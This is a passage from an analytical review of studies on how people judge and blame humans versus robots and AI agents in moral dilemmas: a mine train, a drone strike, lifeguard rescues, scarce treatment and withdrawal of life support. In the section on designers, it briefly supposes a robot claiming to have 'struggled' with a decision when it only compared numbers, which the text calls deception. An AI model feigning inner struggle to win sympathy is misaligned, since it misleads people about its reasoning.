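Two changes made the later experiments more informative. First, researchers rewrote the story to remove the ambiguity. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), the train will lose speed on a long side rail, which explains how the four would survive even if the fifth miner were not there. Second, each participant answered a norm question before learning the decision and a blame question afterwards, so researchers could compare the two in the same sample.

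Some of the experiments also asked what the agent *should* do, which matters because we can't tell from permissibility alone whether doing nothing breaks a norm. A person may think the robot is allowed to sacrifice the one miner without thinking it has to. If people thought that a robot must throw the switch but a human could choose whether to, they would have good reason to blame only the robot for doing nothing, yet their answers about permissibility might be the same for both.

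The largest test so far is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), in which Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues report thirteen studies. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. Blame differed only for inaction, with people blaming a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon notes that this paper and another on euthanasia together report over 20 studies, which he sees as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory will need.

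*Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines* (2019), an earlier talk by Malle, presented results from the mine dilemma while the same seven researchers were preparing a paper on it. Participants gave very similar answers for the robot and the repairman about what was permissible and what the agent should do. The gap in blame for inaction had a d of at least 0.60, or about 15 points if the standard deviation is again 25. These figures were preliminary, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect in the 2025 result.

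Malle also gave an effect size of 0.32 for the interaction, which provides a check on the other half of the 2015 pattern. Researchers commonly express an interaction in a design with four groups as half the difference of the differences. On that convention, the full difference is 0.64, and the gap for inaction accounts for 0.60 or more of it, so the extra blame for the human who throws the switch can be at most about 0.04, or one point on the scale. If 0.32 is instead the full difference, the robot must have received somewhat more blame than the human for acting as well. Both readings are inconsistent with the 20 extra points of blame that the repairman got for throwing the switch in 2015.

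The first paper's claim that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to make the sacrifice has held up well. Its finding that people blame a human more than a robot for making the sacrifice has not held up as a general result. The claim in its subtitle, that people apply different norms to humans and robots, has not held up in this dilemma either. The original researchers did most of the follow-up work themselves, and they changed their minds. By 2021, Scheutz and Malle were already reporting in a book chapter that people impose the same norms on both agents and only judge their decisions differently afterwards.

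The wording of the story changed, and judgments of whether throwing the switch was wrong differed by far more than chance would easily explain, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the 2015 results as simply wrong. But an effect that depends on an ambiguity in one version of a story isn't a good basis for claims about how people think robots should behave.

### People who will not blame a robot

The blame for action may have changed because some participants don't think a robot can deserve blame. After giving a rating, they explain that the robot has no moral compass or free will, or that its programmers are to blame (a 2026 version of the story names them). Malle and his colleagues say that such participants disqualify the robot as a target of blame. In the mine studies that Malle summarised in 2019, 33.5% of participants did so.

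A zero from one of these people means something different from a zero from someone who thinks the robot chose well. If they make up a third of a group and all give zero, while the others give an average of 45, the group's average is 30, which understates how much the others blamed the robot.

This may matter a good deal for the 2015 ratings. If a third of the participants in those averages gave the robot zero on principle, the others must have given it an average of 60 for throwing the switch, the same as the repairman, and about 44 for leaving it alone, compared with the repairman's 12. Without the participants who gave zero on principle, the gap for action would disappear and the gap for inaction would nearly double, which is close to the pattern in the later studies.

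The calculation is an illustration, since some people who call the robot "just a machine" surely still give it some blame. It also can't account for the wrongness verdicts. Even if a third of participants said "not wrong" only because they think a robot can't do wrong, about 20% of the others condemned it for throwing the switch, far below the 49% for the repairman. But the calculation does show that refusing to blame machines can't explain the inaction asymmetry, because such refusals lower the robot's average blame, and its average for inaction is still higher than the human's.

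### The United States and Japan

Nearly all of the early participants were American. Komatsu had tested a translation of the 2015 story in Japan and had not found the same pattern of blame, but the method differed in several ways from the American study's. Komatsu and colleagues therefore designed a closer comparison. One translator put the story into Japanese, another translated it back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers corrected the differences.

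Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect some judgements more than others. Many writers have claimed that people in Japan see robots as helpers that resemble humans, so Japanese participants should be less likely than Americans to rule out blaming a robot. They also expected norms to differ between the two countries. Awad and colleagues had found people in Japan somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several, and had linked this to low "relational mobility", meaning that people tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives. Because a robot has no such relationships to protect, Komatsu and colleagues reasoned that Japanese participants might accept the sacrifice more readily from a robot than from a human, and that Americans would make no such distinction.

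They predicted no cultural difference in blame, because working out whether someone meant to do something, could have avoided it and had a good reason is much the same task in any culture. If the inaction asymmetry comes from that process, it should appear in both countries.

The first experiment recruited 548 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and kept 503 after removing those whose written explanations were missing or made no sense. Of the 240 who read about the robot, 39 (about 16%) disqualified it, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies. This fits the prediction, but the American and Japanese participants answered in different years and were recruited through different sites, which might attract different sorts of people. The second experiment avoided part of this problem by testing a slightly different story in both countries at the same time.

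Taking both experiments together, Komatsu and colleagues found some differences between the countries in who treats a robot as a moral agent and in the norms people apply to it. But participants in both countries blamed the robot more than the human for failing to intervene. This is good evidence that the asymmetry isn't just a product of American attitudes to robots. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the world, since both countries are rich and have a long-standing interest in robotics.

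The Japanese result also suggests that a stricter rule about saving lives is not the only reason people blamed the robot more for inaction. If it were, the asymmetry in blame should change when the norms do, but the pattern of blame stayed the same even though norms varied to some extent between the two countries.

### When the machine gets more blame either way

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people blamed the AI program 12 points more than the railway worker, and this gap did not reliably depend on whether the two acted. So the AI got more blame both for acting and for not acting. This contradicts the 2015 finding that people are more lenient towards a machine that makes the sacrifice. It agrees with the later studies only about inaction.

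The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Suppose the true gap in that experiment was 15 points for inaction and zero for action, as Malle's preliminary figures suggest. The two gaps would then differ by 15 points, but an experiment with about 50 people per group would fail to detect that difference almost half the time. The expected average gap would be 7 or 8 points, and chance could explain why the observed average was 12.

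There could also be a real difference between the machines. A repair robot in a mine has a body and a job to do, and a reader may picture it as a colleague of the repairman. An AI program that controls a railway switch is more like part of the railway. Someone who thinks the program should not make such decisions may blame it for whatever it does. The program was tested in one experiment and the robot in a long series, so the evidence for the inaction asymmetry is stronger than the evidence for a general penalty for machines. But one group of researchers and their collaborators ran all the experiments in that series, and independent teams have not reproduced the pattern as clearly.

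### Sympathy for someone who could not do it

Malle uses elimination to explain why people blame the robot more for not acting, even though they think humans and robots should do the same thing. Blame depends on which norm the agent broke, what happened as a result, whether the agent meant to do it, and whether its reasons justify it. People apply similar norms to both agents, the same four miners die, and both agents decide deliberately. Only the reasons remain, so participants must see some justification for the repairman's inaction that they do not see for the robot's.

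He suggests that people blame the repairman less for not throwing the switch because they imagine themselves in his place. Sending a train towards a man who doesn't know it is coming feels terribly hard, so they can understand why the repairman held back, even if they still think he should have acted. They make no such allowance for the robot, because they can't easily imagine being one or don't suppose that it finds anything hard.

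This account is incomplete, because the repairman who throws the switch faces an equally terrible choice. If sympathy for his position lowered blame in general, people would blame the human less than the robot whatever he did, but the later studies find the gap only for inaction. People must therefore be sympathizing with the difficulty of killing in particular, which excuses someone only if he could not bring himself to kill.

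The elimination argument also leaves out some possibilities. People may think that a robot built to look after the rails has less excuse for freezing. They may also expect a robot to choose the utilitarian option, as Myers and Everett's participants expected of AI advisers, without holding it to a different norm. People may blame a robot more for letting four people die partly because this is unexpected or seems to be a malfunction. Scheutz and Malle, however, once suggested that people expect a machine to do nothing, and both suggestions can't be right about the same participants.

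Malle counted how often participants in nine studies mentioned in their written explanations that the decision was difficult. No more than about a quarter of any group did. If only those people had reduced the repairman's blame, each would have had to take off around 60 points to produce an average difference of 15, and most would have given him less than 60 to begin with. So if sympathy is the cause, it must also influence many people who never mention it. That is quite possible, since people often can't say why they judge as they do, but it makes the explanations weak evidence.

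A more direct test used a version of the story in which the robot "struggles with the difficult decision" while time runs short. If people blame robots more because they don't imagine them struggling, this description should shrink the gap. The difference in blame for inaction did shrink, from a d of about 0.60 to 0.25, or from 15 points to about 6.

This is encouraging for the sympathy explanation, but there are two problems. First, the other mine studies for which Malle gave sample sizes had between 265 and 364 participants in four groups. In a study of that size, the margin of error on each d is about 0.3, so the true remaining gap could be zero or nearly as large as before. Second, besides describing a struggle, the new wording told participants that the robot was running out of time, which is itself an excuse, and implied that the robot had something like an inner life. Any of these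 could have reduced the blame.

By 2025, after thirteen studies, Malle and his colleagues still described the evidence for their sympathy explanation as mixed. That seems right, since the inaction asymmetry is considerably better established than its cause. Someone could accept the asymmetry and still reject sympathy entirely as its cause.

What designers should do depends on the cause. Scheutz and Malle argue that if people can't infer a machine's justification for a decision, the machine will have to state it. For instance, a robot might say that it held back because it was not permitted to direct a train at anyone. People could then assess that reason, though they might still reject it. If the robot said it had struggled, it would be asking for the sympathy that people give the repairman, and it would be deceiving them if it had only compared two numbers.

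## Ordering or cancelling a missile strike

In the rail-switch story, neither the repairman nor the robot has a superior, but most people who make lethal decisions as part of their job do. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) places a similar dilemma inside a military chain of command. Participants read about an Air Force pilot who operates a drone remotely, a fully autonomous drone with an AI on board, or an "AI decision agent".

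The drone is watching a terrorist compound when the agent detects two suicide bombers. They are about to leave for a crowded area, where they would very likely kill dozens of civilians. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. Then the agent notices a child playing just outside the compound, within the blast radius. A computer simulation estimates an 80% risk that the strike would kill the child. The agent either launches the strike or cancels it. Cancelling keeps the child safe but makes a bombing very likely.

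This is a side-effect dilemma because the child's death would do nothing to stop the bombers. Unlike the mine story, it involves risks of death rather than certain deaths, and the agent's superiors have already taken a position.

### Wrong to launch, wrong to cancel

In the first study, 720 people learned what the agent had decided, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated the agent's blame. Malle and colleagues excluded participants who denied that a machine could be a moral agent, which matters a good deal for the results. The table gives the share of the remaining participants who called each decision wrong, with results for the AI and the drone combined.

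| | Cancels the strike | Launches the strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% | +11 |
| Machine | 20% | 28% | −8 |

The difference between the two differences is 11 − (−8) = 19 points. About 90 people judged each of the pilot's decisions and about 160 judged each of the machines', which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points.

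Most of the 19 points come from launching, for which 28% condemned a machine and 15% condemned the pilot. That 13-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 10, so it is fair evidence that people judged a machine more harshly for launching. The gap for cancelling is only 6 points, with a margin of about 11, which is weak evidence that they judged the pilot more harshly for that choice.

For blame, the human-machine asymmetry was small (d = 0.22). This figure compares the gap between blame for cancelling and blame for launching across the pilot and the machines. Malle's 2019 talk on the same research put the pilot's gap alone at d = 0.55 in one study and 0.58 in another. If the 0.22 is half the difference between the pilot's gap and the machines' gap, as is common, the full difference is 0.44. Subtracting that from the pilot's 0.55 leaves a gap of about 0.11 for the machines. The decision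 thus made a noticeable difference to how much people blamed the pilot, but hardly any to how much they blamed the machines.

### The same advice for all three

Different views about what the pilot and the machines should do don't seem to explain why people judged their decisions differently. In the second and third studies, Malle and colleagues asked what the agent should do as well as how much blame it deserved. About 80% to 83% of people said that it should launch the strike, whichever agent they had read about, but the pattern of blame still differed.

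Given its group sizes, the second study could have missed a difference of up to about 8 points between two agents. More importantly, asking which option the agent should take cannot measure how strongly people hold that view. About four in five participants in the later studies wanted the pilot to launch, but only 26% in the first study called it wrong to cancel. Unless the samples were very different, many people must think launching is better without thinking the pilot was wrong to cancel. People could therefore hold the AI to a stricter duty than the pilot even though their answers about the two matched.

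The large majority in favor of launching also depends on the details of the scenario. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* describes research in which more than 2,000 people in the United States and Britain considered whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if doing so would also kill a bystander. About one in four Americans supported the strike when the bystander was a civilian, compared with 53% when the bystander was unidentified. Support was lower in Britain.

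Malle and colleagues gave participants more reasons to favour a strike. Lawyers and commanders had approved it, dozens of lives were at stake, and the child had a one in five chance of surviving. In a case where most people oppose the strike, they might not apply the same norms to humans and machines, and the asymmetry in blame could change too.

### Excused by orders

Malle and colleagues use the chain of command to explain why people blame a human pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blame a drone or an AI about equally for either. When a pilot launches, the superiors who approved the strike share responsibility for it, which gives the pilot an excuse that is lost by going against them and cancelling. People don't think of a drone or an AI as having superiors in the same sense, so its blame doesn't change much with the decision.

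This explanation fits the judgments of wrongness rather well, since the pilot was judged more leniently than the machines, most clearly for launching, where approval from superiors should help most. A simpler possibility is that people dislike machines deciding to kill, as Bigman and Gray found with their own drone stories. That could explain why more people condemned a machine for launching, but not why the pilot got more blame for cancelling than for launching, or why people with this dislike would say just as often that a machine should launch as that the pilot should.

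Participants' written explanations offer some support. In the first study, about 28% of those who judged the pilot mentioned the command structure, averaged over the two decisions, compared with about 11% for the AI and 7% for the drone. In the second, the figures were about 26%, 11% and 14%. Everyone had read that lawyers and commanders had approved the strike, but people mentioned it two or three times as often when the agent was human. Still, nearly three-quarters of those who judged the pilot did not mention it. They may have considered it without saying so, or had other reasons.

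The story also fits the explanation imperfectly. Approving a strike is different from ordering one, so a pilot who cancels has not clearly disobeyed anyone. The approval comes before the child in the story, so some participants may have thought that the lawyers and commanders did not know about the child. In that case, their approval is a poor excuse for launching, and cancelling hardly defies them. Others probably took the approval as a general sign that the mission was legitimate.

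Malle and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the pilot full authority. In the new version, the pilot checks in again with the lawyers and commanders, who confirm that "either option is supportable" and leave the decision to the pilot. If people had blamed the pilot for going against superiors, the difference in blame between cancelling and launching should shrink in this version.

The gap shrank, but the statistical evidence was marginal, so chance could explain the change. The test was also not very sensitive. The versions that Malle presented in 2019 had between 83 and 90 people in each group. A study with groups of that size would detect the complete disappearance of a gap of 0.58 about three times in four, but would detect a halving of the gap only about one time in four. A marginal result is roughly what one would expect if orders accounted for part of the pilot's gap, and it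 would not be very surprising if they accounted for none of it.

Even a clear result would have had more than one interpretation. The extra sentence gives the pilot authority, but it also tells participants that experts consider cancelling acceptable, which could by itself lower the blame for cancelling. Changing the machine's position would be more informative. If participants read that the AI answered to a commander who had explicitly ordered it to launch, the chain-of-command account predicts that they would blame it more for cancelling than for launching. If they still blamed it equally for both, something other than how clearly the story describes the machine's place in the hierarchy would have to explain why people judge the pilot and the AI differently.

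### The people left out

In the first study, Malle and colleagues excluded 29% of those who judged the AI and 51% of those who judged the drone because they denied that the machine could be a moral agent. As in the mine studies, they identified these people from participants' written explanations. Malle's talk gives similar exclusion rates, 27.5% and 48.6%.

About a quarter of the sample rejected the question when the machine was described as an AI agent, and about half did when it was described as a drone, even though the stories were nearly identical and the drone had a state-of-the-art AI on board. The word "agent" may have encouraged people to treat the machine as one, while "drone" probably made them think of a piece of equipment.

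These exclusions are the main weakness of the research because random assignment no longer keeps the groups comparable. Participants who read about a machine could be excluded for writing that it has no free will, but those who read about the pilot had no reason to write this. People who would have written it about a machine therefore stayed in the pilot's group but were removed from the machines' groups.

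This can create an asymmetry. Suppose half of all people reject machine moral agency, and that these sceptics also strongly respect authority. They would give a pilot 60 points of blame for cancelling an approved strike and 20 for launching it. Everyone else gives 40 points for either decision, whoever makes it. The pilot's averages are then 50 for cancelling and 30 for launching. Once the researchers remove the sceptics from the group judging the machine, its averages are 40 for both decisions. People would then seem to excuse a human who follows orders but not a machine, even though everyone left in that group holds the two to the same standard.

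There is no evidence that sceptics about machines have more respect for military authority, and the bias could equally run the other way and hide part of a real asymmetry. The trouble is that the data can't show which. With about 40% of the machines' judges missing, the answers they might have given make a considerable difference:

- If they had all said "not wrong" to either decision, the machines' figures would fall to about 12% for cancelling and 17% for launching, and the 19-point difference of differences would fall to 16.
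- If they had judged the machines as other participants judged the pilot, the machines' figures would be about 22% and 23%. The difference of differences would be about 11 points, which is within the margin of error.

Two details count against the idea that the exclusions produced the pattern. First, after the exclusions, the groups that read about launching and cancelling were still almost equal in size for each machine (69 and 66 people in one case, 96 and 93 in the other), so people do not seem to have rejected a machine's moral agency because of what it decided. The comparison between a machine's two decisions is therefore fairly safe, and the exclusions are mainly a problem for the comparison with the pilot. Second, Malle describes no gap in blame between launching and cancelling for either machine, although the researchers excluded far more of the people who judged the drone. If the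 exclusions had produced the pattern, we would expect it to differ more between the AI and the drone.

Malle and colleagues defend the exclusions by limiting their conclusions to people who are comfortable making moral judgements about a machine. On this view, a zero from someone who refuses on principle to blame a drone is not a real blame rating.

That is a reasonable account of what such ratings mean, but it does not restore the random comparison. The researchers could have had both interpretable ratings and a random comparison by asking everybody, before they read any story, whether a machine can deserve blame, and then removing the sceptics from all three groups, including the pilot's. The conclusions are also narrower than the paper's title suggests, since they describe how only about half of people "morally evaluate" an autonomous drone. The other half also matters for predicting how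 the public would react to a real strike, or whom they would hold responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime.

### The reverse of the mine train

If launching the missile corresponds to throwing the switch, the strike dilemma gave the opposite result from the mine dilemma. In the mine dilemma, tested in 2015, more people condemned the repairman for acting than for holding back, and the reverse was true of the robot. In the strike dilemma, more people condemned the human for holding back than for acting, and the reverse was true of the machine. The gap between condemnation for acting and for holding back differed between human and machine by 51 points in the mine dilemma and by 19 points in the opposite direction in the strike dilemma.

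The drone pilot, who got more blame for cancelling, is also a clear exception to the pattern Malle and Scheutz described in the early mine studies, so it cannot be a general rule that people want machines to make sacrifices for the greater good and humans to refrain from them.

The sympathy explanation for the mine results does not carry over easily either. Killing a child is surely at least as hard as sending a train towards a miner, so if people excuse someone who could not bring himself to kill, they should have judged the pilot who cancelled leniently. Scheutz and Malle later proposed a broader account, in which people see more justifications for a human's decision than for a machine's because they can imagine the human's situation. The justification is the difficulty of killing in the mine case and the approval of superiors in the strike case. This account fits both results, but only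 because the researchers chose a suitable justification for each story after seeing the judgements. It would be more convincing if it predicted which justification people will use in a new case where the two support opposite choices, as they do for the pilot.

Part of the conflict may come from treating cancelling as inaction. In the mine story, nobody has approved anything, and the train stays on its track if the repairman does nothing. In the strike story, the mission already has approval, so cancelling is arguably the step that changes the course of events. If people are judging whether the agent goes along with what was already under way, the strike and the later mine studies agree. In both, people are more lenient towards a human who goes along with it (the pilot who launches, or the repairman who leaves the switch alone) than towards a machine that does the same. No experiment in this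 series tests that reading directly. A researcher could do so by comparing a strike that launches automatically unless the agent stops it with one that launches only if the agent orders it.

### Other tests, and soldiers' judgements

Malle and colleagues found in more than one of their own samples that people blamed the pilot more for cancelling, but no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest test is *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, which reports three studies with 628 people on cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Some of the cases involved military decisions. People blamed an agent more when it broke a norm, and in the first two studies this increase was about the same for humans and machines.

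If people generally thought that rules and superiors bind humans more than machines, a human who broke a norm should have attracted more of this extra blame. The result therefore counts mildly against the chain-of-command account. It doesn't refute the account, because breaking a norm differs from going against a commander, and the presence of a second agent could change how people judge the first.

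Soldiers would be especially useful participants because they know what a superior's approval does and doesn't oblige a pilot to do, while most people recruited online have to guess. The closest military evidence comes from a Dutch project that began with Verdiesen (2017), *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*. In one of the project's surveys, 149 Dutch military personnel and 90 civilians at the Ministry of Defence read about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul. The drone attacks an approaching car, killing the four people inside and five children playing nearby. On average, these participants gave a human-operated drone 23 points of blame out of 100 and two versions of an autonomous drone 15 and 18. A separate online sample of 294 civilians blamed the autonomous drone more than the human-operated one.

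The surveys don't establish that soldiers blame humans more and civilians blame machines more. Participants in every group rated the statement that "the drone is to blame for the action", even when a human was operating it. Some might have given the drone zero because they held the operator entirely responsible, while others might have taken "the drone" to include its operator. The two samples also differed in nationality and in how the researchers recruited them. Since the drone always attacked, the surveys cannot show whether soldiers would blame a pilot more than a machine for calling off a strike.

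Other studies with military participants addressed different questions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. The researchers measured the cadets' decisions and their sense of control over them, but did not ask them to judge another operator. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers varied nine features of military AI, including how much oversight it has, to see which make service members willing to work with it. Willingness to work with a weapon is a poor measure of blame, because an officer could trust a drone's aim and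 still condemn its decision to fire on a compound with a child outside.

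## Rescue, scarce treatment and the end of life

In both the mine and the drone strike dilemmas, one option is not to act. If people judge inaction more harshly in machines than in humans, that alone could make them seem to apply different standards to sacrificing one life for several. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, avoided this problem by using a dilemma in which the agent has to act either way.

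In one rescue scenario, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to reach the fisherman or the pair, but not both. Rescuing the pair saves more lives, but they caused the accident and the fisherman did nothing wrong. Sundvall and colleagues call the intuition that the innocent should come first "folk justice", and they leave open whether it comes from wanting to protect the innocent or to punish the guilty. They ran seven experiments with 3,752 people in total, and a web survey that about 19,000 people answered.

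### Guilt counts for more than numbers

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read one version of the story with one ending. Sundvall and colleagues combined five ratings of the lifeguard's decision into an approval score from 1 to 7. The robot scored 1.0 points higher for rescuing the fisherman than for rescuing the motorboaters. The human scored only 0.3 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the robot lost more approval than the human for saving the larger number, the opposite of what one would expect if people wanted machines to save as many lives as possible. But the evidence was weak, because the gap between the two differences was 0.7 points and its margin of error was almost as large.

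Two experiments in a Helsinki library varied the robot's appearance and whether it could think for itself. Participants rated an android (a human-shaped robot) lower for rescuing the motorboaters regardless of whether it had this ability, but they rated a floating drone lower only when it could think for itself. The drone result fits poorly with the idea that people object to machines because machines lack minds.

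In 2020 the Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio put the robot version on its website. Visitors rated how acceptable each rescue would be, again from 1 to 7. Rescuing the fisherman averaged 6.32 and rescuing the drunk motorboaters 2.94. Visitors then considered a version in which an engine fault caused the crash and nobody was to blame. Rescuing one person averaged 4.93 and rescuing two averaged 5.10, so respondents found saving one almost as acceptable as saving two. This small difference is surprising and may partly reflect the order of the questions, since everyone saw the drunken version first. The survey did not include a human lifeguard, so it does not show whether people would want a human to act differently from a robot.

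Sundvall and colleagues then ran three larger experiments, two with English speakers (912 and 915 people) and one with 811 Czechs. Each participant judged either a human or an android rescuer and rated both possible rescues. The researchers also varied who had been drunk in the story. The table gives the android's average acceptability rating minus the human's, so a negative number means participants judged the android more harshly. The margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.3 points.

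| The lifeguard rescues | The lifeguard leaves | English speakers | Czechs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drunk motorboaters | An innocent fisherman | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| A drunk fisherman | Two innocent motorboaters | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Two motorboaters | A fisherman who is equally innocent or equally drunk | −0.05 | Not tested |
| One fisherman | Two motorboaters who are equally innocent or equally drunk | −0.49 | Not tested |

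The top row repeats the choice from the first experiment. The asymmetry was absent among English speakers and modest among Czechs. Together, the two samples suggest a penalty for the android of about 0.2 points, just beyond the margin of error. The small Finnish experiments probably overestimated this penalty.

They also made people seem more lenient towards human lifeguards than they are. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), a later paper from the same research programme, summarises the rescue studies as showing that people accept either choice from a human lifeguard. In the larger experiments, however, English speakers rated rescuing the guilty 2.3 points less acceptable than rescuing the innocent, and Czechs rated it 1.6 points less acceptable. Those averages cover both agents, but the gaps in the table are much too small for people to have objected only to the machine's choice. The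 change of method may explain the different results, because someone who rates both rescues has to compare them, whereas the first participants judged a single decision and may have been reluctant to condemn a lifeguard who had just saved two people.

The penalty was largest when the android rescued a drunk fisherman and left two innocent people to drown, which is the worse choice by both number and guilt. When the victims did not differ in guilt, the original pattern reversed. The android lost approval for saving one person instead of two, but not for saving two. A robot that saves the larger group can therefore receive less approval than a human or the same amount, depending on whether the group caused the accident.

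Sundvall and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that participants rated robots 0.29 standard deviations below humans for rescuing guilty people and 0.06 below for rescuing innocent ones. The first difference is fairly small, and the second could be due to chance. They interpret this to mean that people judge robots more harshly than humans for bad decisions but approve of both about equally for good ones.

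The rating scale might produce part of this pattern. In the web survey, 72.5% of respondents gave the robot the highest possible rating for rescuing the innocent fisherman. That leaves a human lifeguard little room to score higher, so a real preference for the human might not show up in the ratings. This matters less where the victims were equally innocent or guilty, provided that ratings there were near the 5 points that survey respondents gave.

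A dislike of idle robots can't explain the difference, because neither lifeguard has the option of doing nothing. Nor can a chain of command, which might excuse a drone pilot, because no one gives the lifeguard orders. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that people may be lenient towards the human because rescuing a drowning person is dangerous. But the danger is there whichever party the lifeguard swims to, and the leniency appeared mainly for the less popular choices.

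### Fairness when there is not enough for everyone

A lifeguard who can reach only one boat and a hospital with too few beds both have to allocate a scarce resource. They could try to do the most good overall, or to be fair to the people who need help, for instance by giving everyone with an equally strong claim an equal chance.

Many people care about equal chances even when this may lead to a somewhat worse outcome. In one experiment in *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), an emergency operator has one ambulance for two accidents, and at each accident a driver will become paraplegic without quick treatment. At one of them, the ambulance would also spare a second person a bruised ankle. About half the participants chose to flip a coin, perhaps because they thought the bruise too minor to decide the matter. When the second person would otherwise lose a finger,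 about 60% sent the ambulance to the accident where it could help both people, but roughly a third still preferred the coin.

A harsher experiment in the same series produced a similar pattern. In its scenario, a terrorist drone is about to strike, and five civilians will die wherever the defender shoots it down. When the only difference was that one building had a beautiful garden, 54% of participants chose a coin flip. When one building was a landmark, 18% did. Over 91% said the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims, so most of those who chose to spare the landmark did not think the people near it mattered more.

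These experiments did not include a machine. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff compared human and AI decision-makers in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025). According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), Kneer and Viehoff found that when resources are scarce, people more often think an AI should put fairness above total welfare than think a human should.

Kneer and Viehoff call this kind of difference an agent-type value fork, meaning that people want one value to guide the human and another to guide the AI in the same situation. In *Value Forks*, Kneer presents this as a finding about popular morality and notes that popular morality need not agree with what is right. A fork is a difference in norm judgements, so there is no fork if people want a human and a robot to do the same thing but blame the robot more for failing to do it. By this standard, most of the rescue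 results are not forks, because participants preferred that both lifeguards save the innocent.

The metaphor of a fork may suggest too sharp a split. People can want something "more often" from one agent than from the other even when most people want the same thing from both. If 20% wanted a human to put fairness first and 30% wanted an AI to, the standards would differ, but a hospital that programmed its system to maximise welfare would still be doing what the majority wanted.

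One possible reason people want more fairness from an AI is that a program applies the same policy to thousands of patients and would repeat a small disadvantage for one group indefinitely, while a human decision seems like a single event. People may also be uncomfortable with a machine ranking patients by how much good their treatment would do. Giving equal chances requires less discretion, and in the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people readily accepted AI for upholding rules that others had settled. Both explanations are speculative.

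### Where a fork may not show

Chen and Xie also report that Kneer and Viehoff do not expect much difference between agents in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most people already favour saving more lives. Part of the reason could be that, with such a majority, few people are close enough to the dividing line for a small shift to change their answer. Suppose that people's leanings towards the sacrifice follow a bell curve, and that making the agent an AI shifts everyone's leaning by 0.3 standard deviations in favour. Support that started at 50% would rise to 62%, but support that started at 90% would rise only to 94%, and even a large study might miss a difference of four points.

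This effect is weaker in the mine dilemma, because agreement is not that high. In Chen and Xie's own experiment, 73% said the repairman should divert the train and 79% said the robot should, a difference that could be due to chance. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would have raised 73% to 82%. With about 250 people judging each agent, the result can't rule out a shift of that size.

A ceiling effect could also hide a wish for machines to be more utilitarian than humans, but not a wish for them to be less so. If people were 0.3 standard deviations less inclined to want the sacrifice from a robot, support would fall from 73% to about 62%, and Chen and Xie would very probably have noticed. So a ceiling effect cannot explain why the mine dilemma showed no preference for machines to be fairer than humans. A better explanation may be that the story has no fair option, such as a coin toss. People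 can want an AI to be fairer than a human without wanting it to be more reluctant to throw a switch.

### Treating a patient by force

Medical decisions also involve what the patient wants, which the boat and train scenarios leave out. In 2022, Michael Laakasuo, who also led the research on rescue, and his colleagues studied this using stories about a nurse ordered to medicate a patient by force. According to Sundvall and colleagues' summary of the findings, participants judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for obeying the order, but at least as favourably for refusing it.

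Forced medication is not a lethal choice, but the pattern resembles the one for the drone strike. In both cases, people were harsher on a machine than on a human for doing what superiors had approved, but not for refusing. This is some evidence that orders excuse a human more than a machine, but not strong evidence, because people may simply find it worse for a machine than for a person to use force on a patient, whoever gave the order. A story in which the nurse decides without orders would help to separate these explanations.

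### Withdrawing life support

Doctors who withdraw life support make a lethal choice. The paper on euthanasia that Bonnefon mentions in his editorial reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support.

It made little difference whether the AI had final authority. Participants still approved less of withdrawal when the AI only recommended it. The researchers name the level of automation as one factor influencing the asymmetry, but reducing the AI to an adviser evidently did not remove it. This is compatible with the surgery vignettes, in which most people wanted the doctor to hear the computer's recommendation, because the questions were different. People can welcome a second opinion in general and still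 think worse of a particular recommendation to let someone die because a machine made it.

The difference also disappeared when the doctor carried out active euthanasia at the patient's demand. Passive euthanasia usually means withdrawing treatment and letting the patient die, while active euthanasia means acting to end the patient's life, such as by giving a lethal injection. One might expect people to object more to an AI in the active cases, where it does the killing.

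But the active cases also included removing a respirator because the patient demanded it. Physically, that is much the same as withdrawing life support. The obvious difference is that the patient asked for it, so the patient's wish seems to explain the results better than the method does. The researchers also point to the patient's autonomy. Confirming this would require varying the request and the method separately, and including a patient who had asked to stay alive. It would also help to know how small a difference the experiments could detect. They averaged about 730 people each, so they were unlikely to miss a moderate gap but could have missed a small one.

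The researchers traced the asymmetry partly to beliefs that AI is less competent than a human doctor and less able to explain its decisions. Doubts about competence would explain why the asymmetry centers on withdrawing life support, since a wrongful withdrawal is final, whereas life support that was wrongly continued can be stopped later. These doubts would matter less when a patient demands to die, because the decision then depends less on predicting recovery. The patient has also supplied a reason, so it matters less that the AI may be unable to give one.

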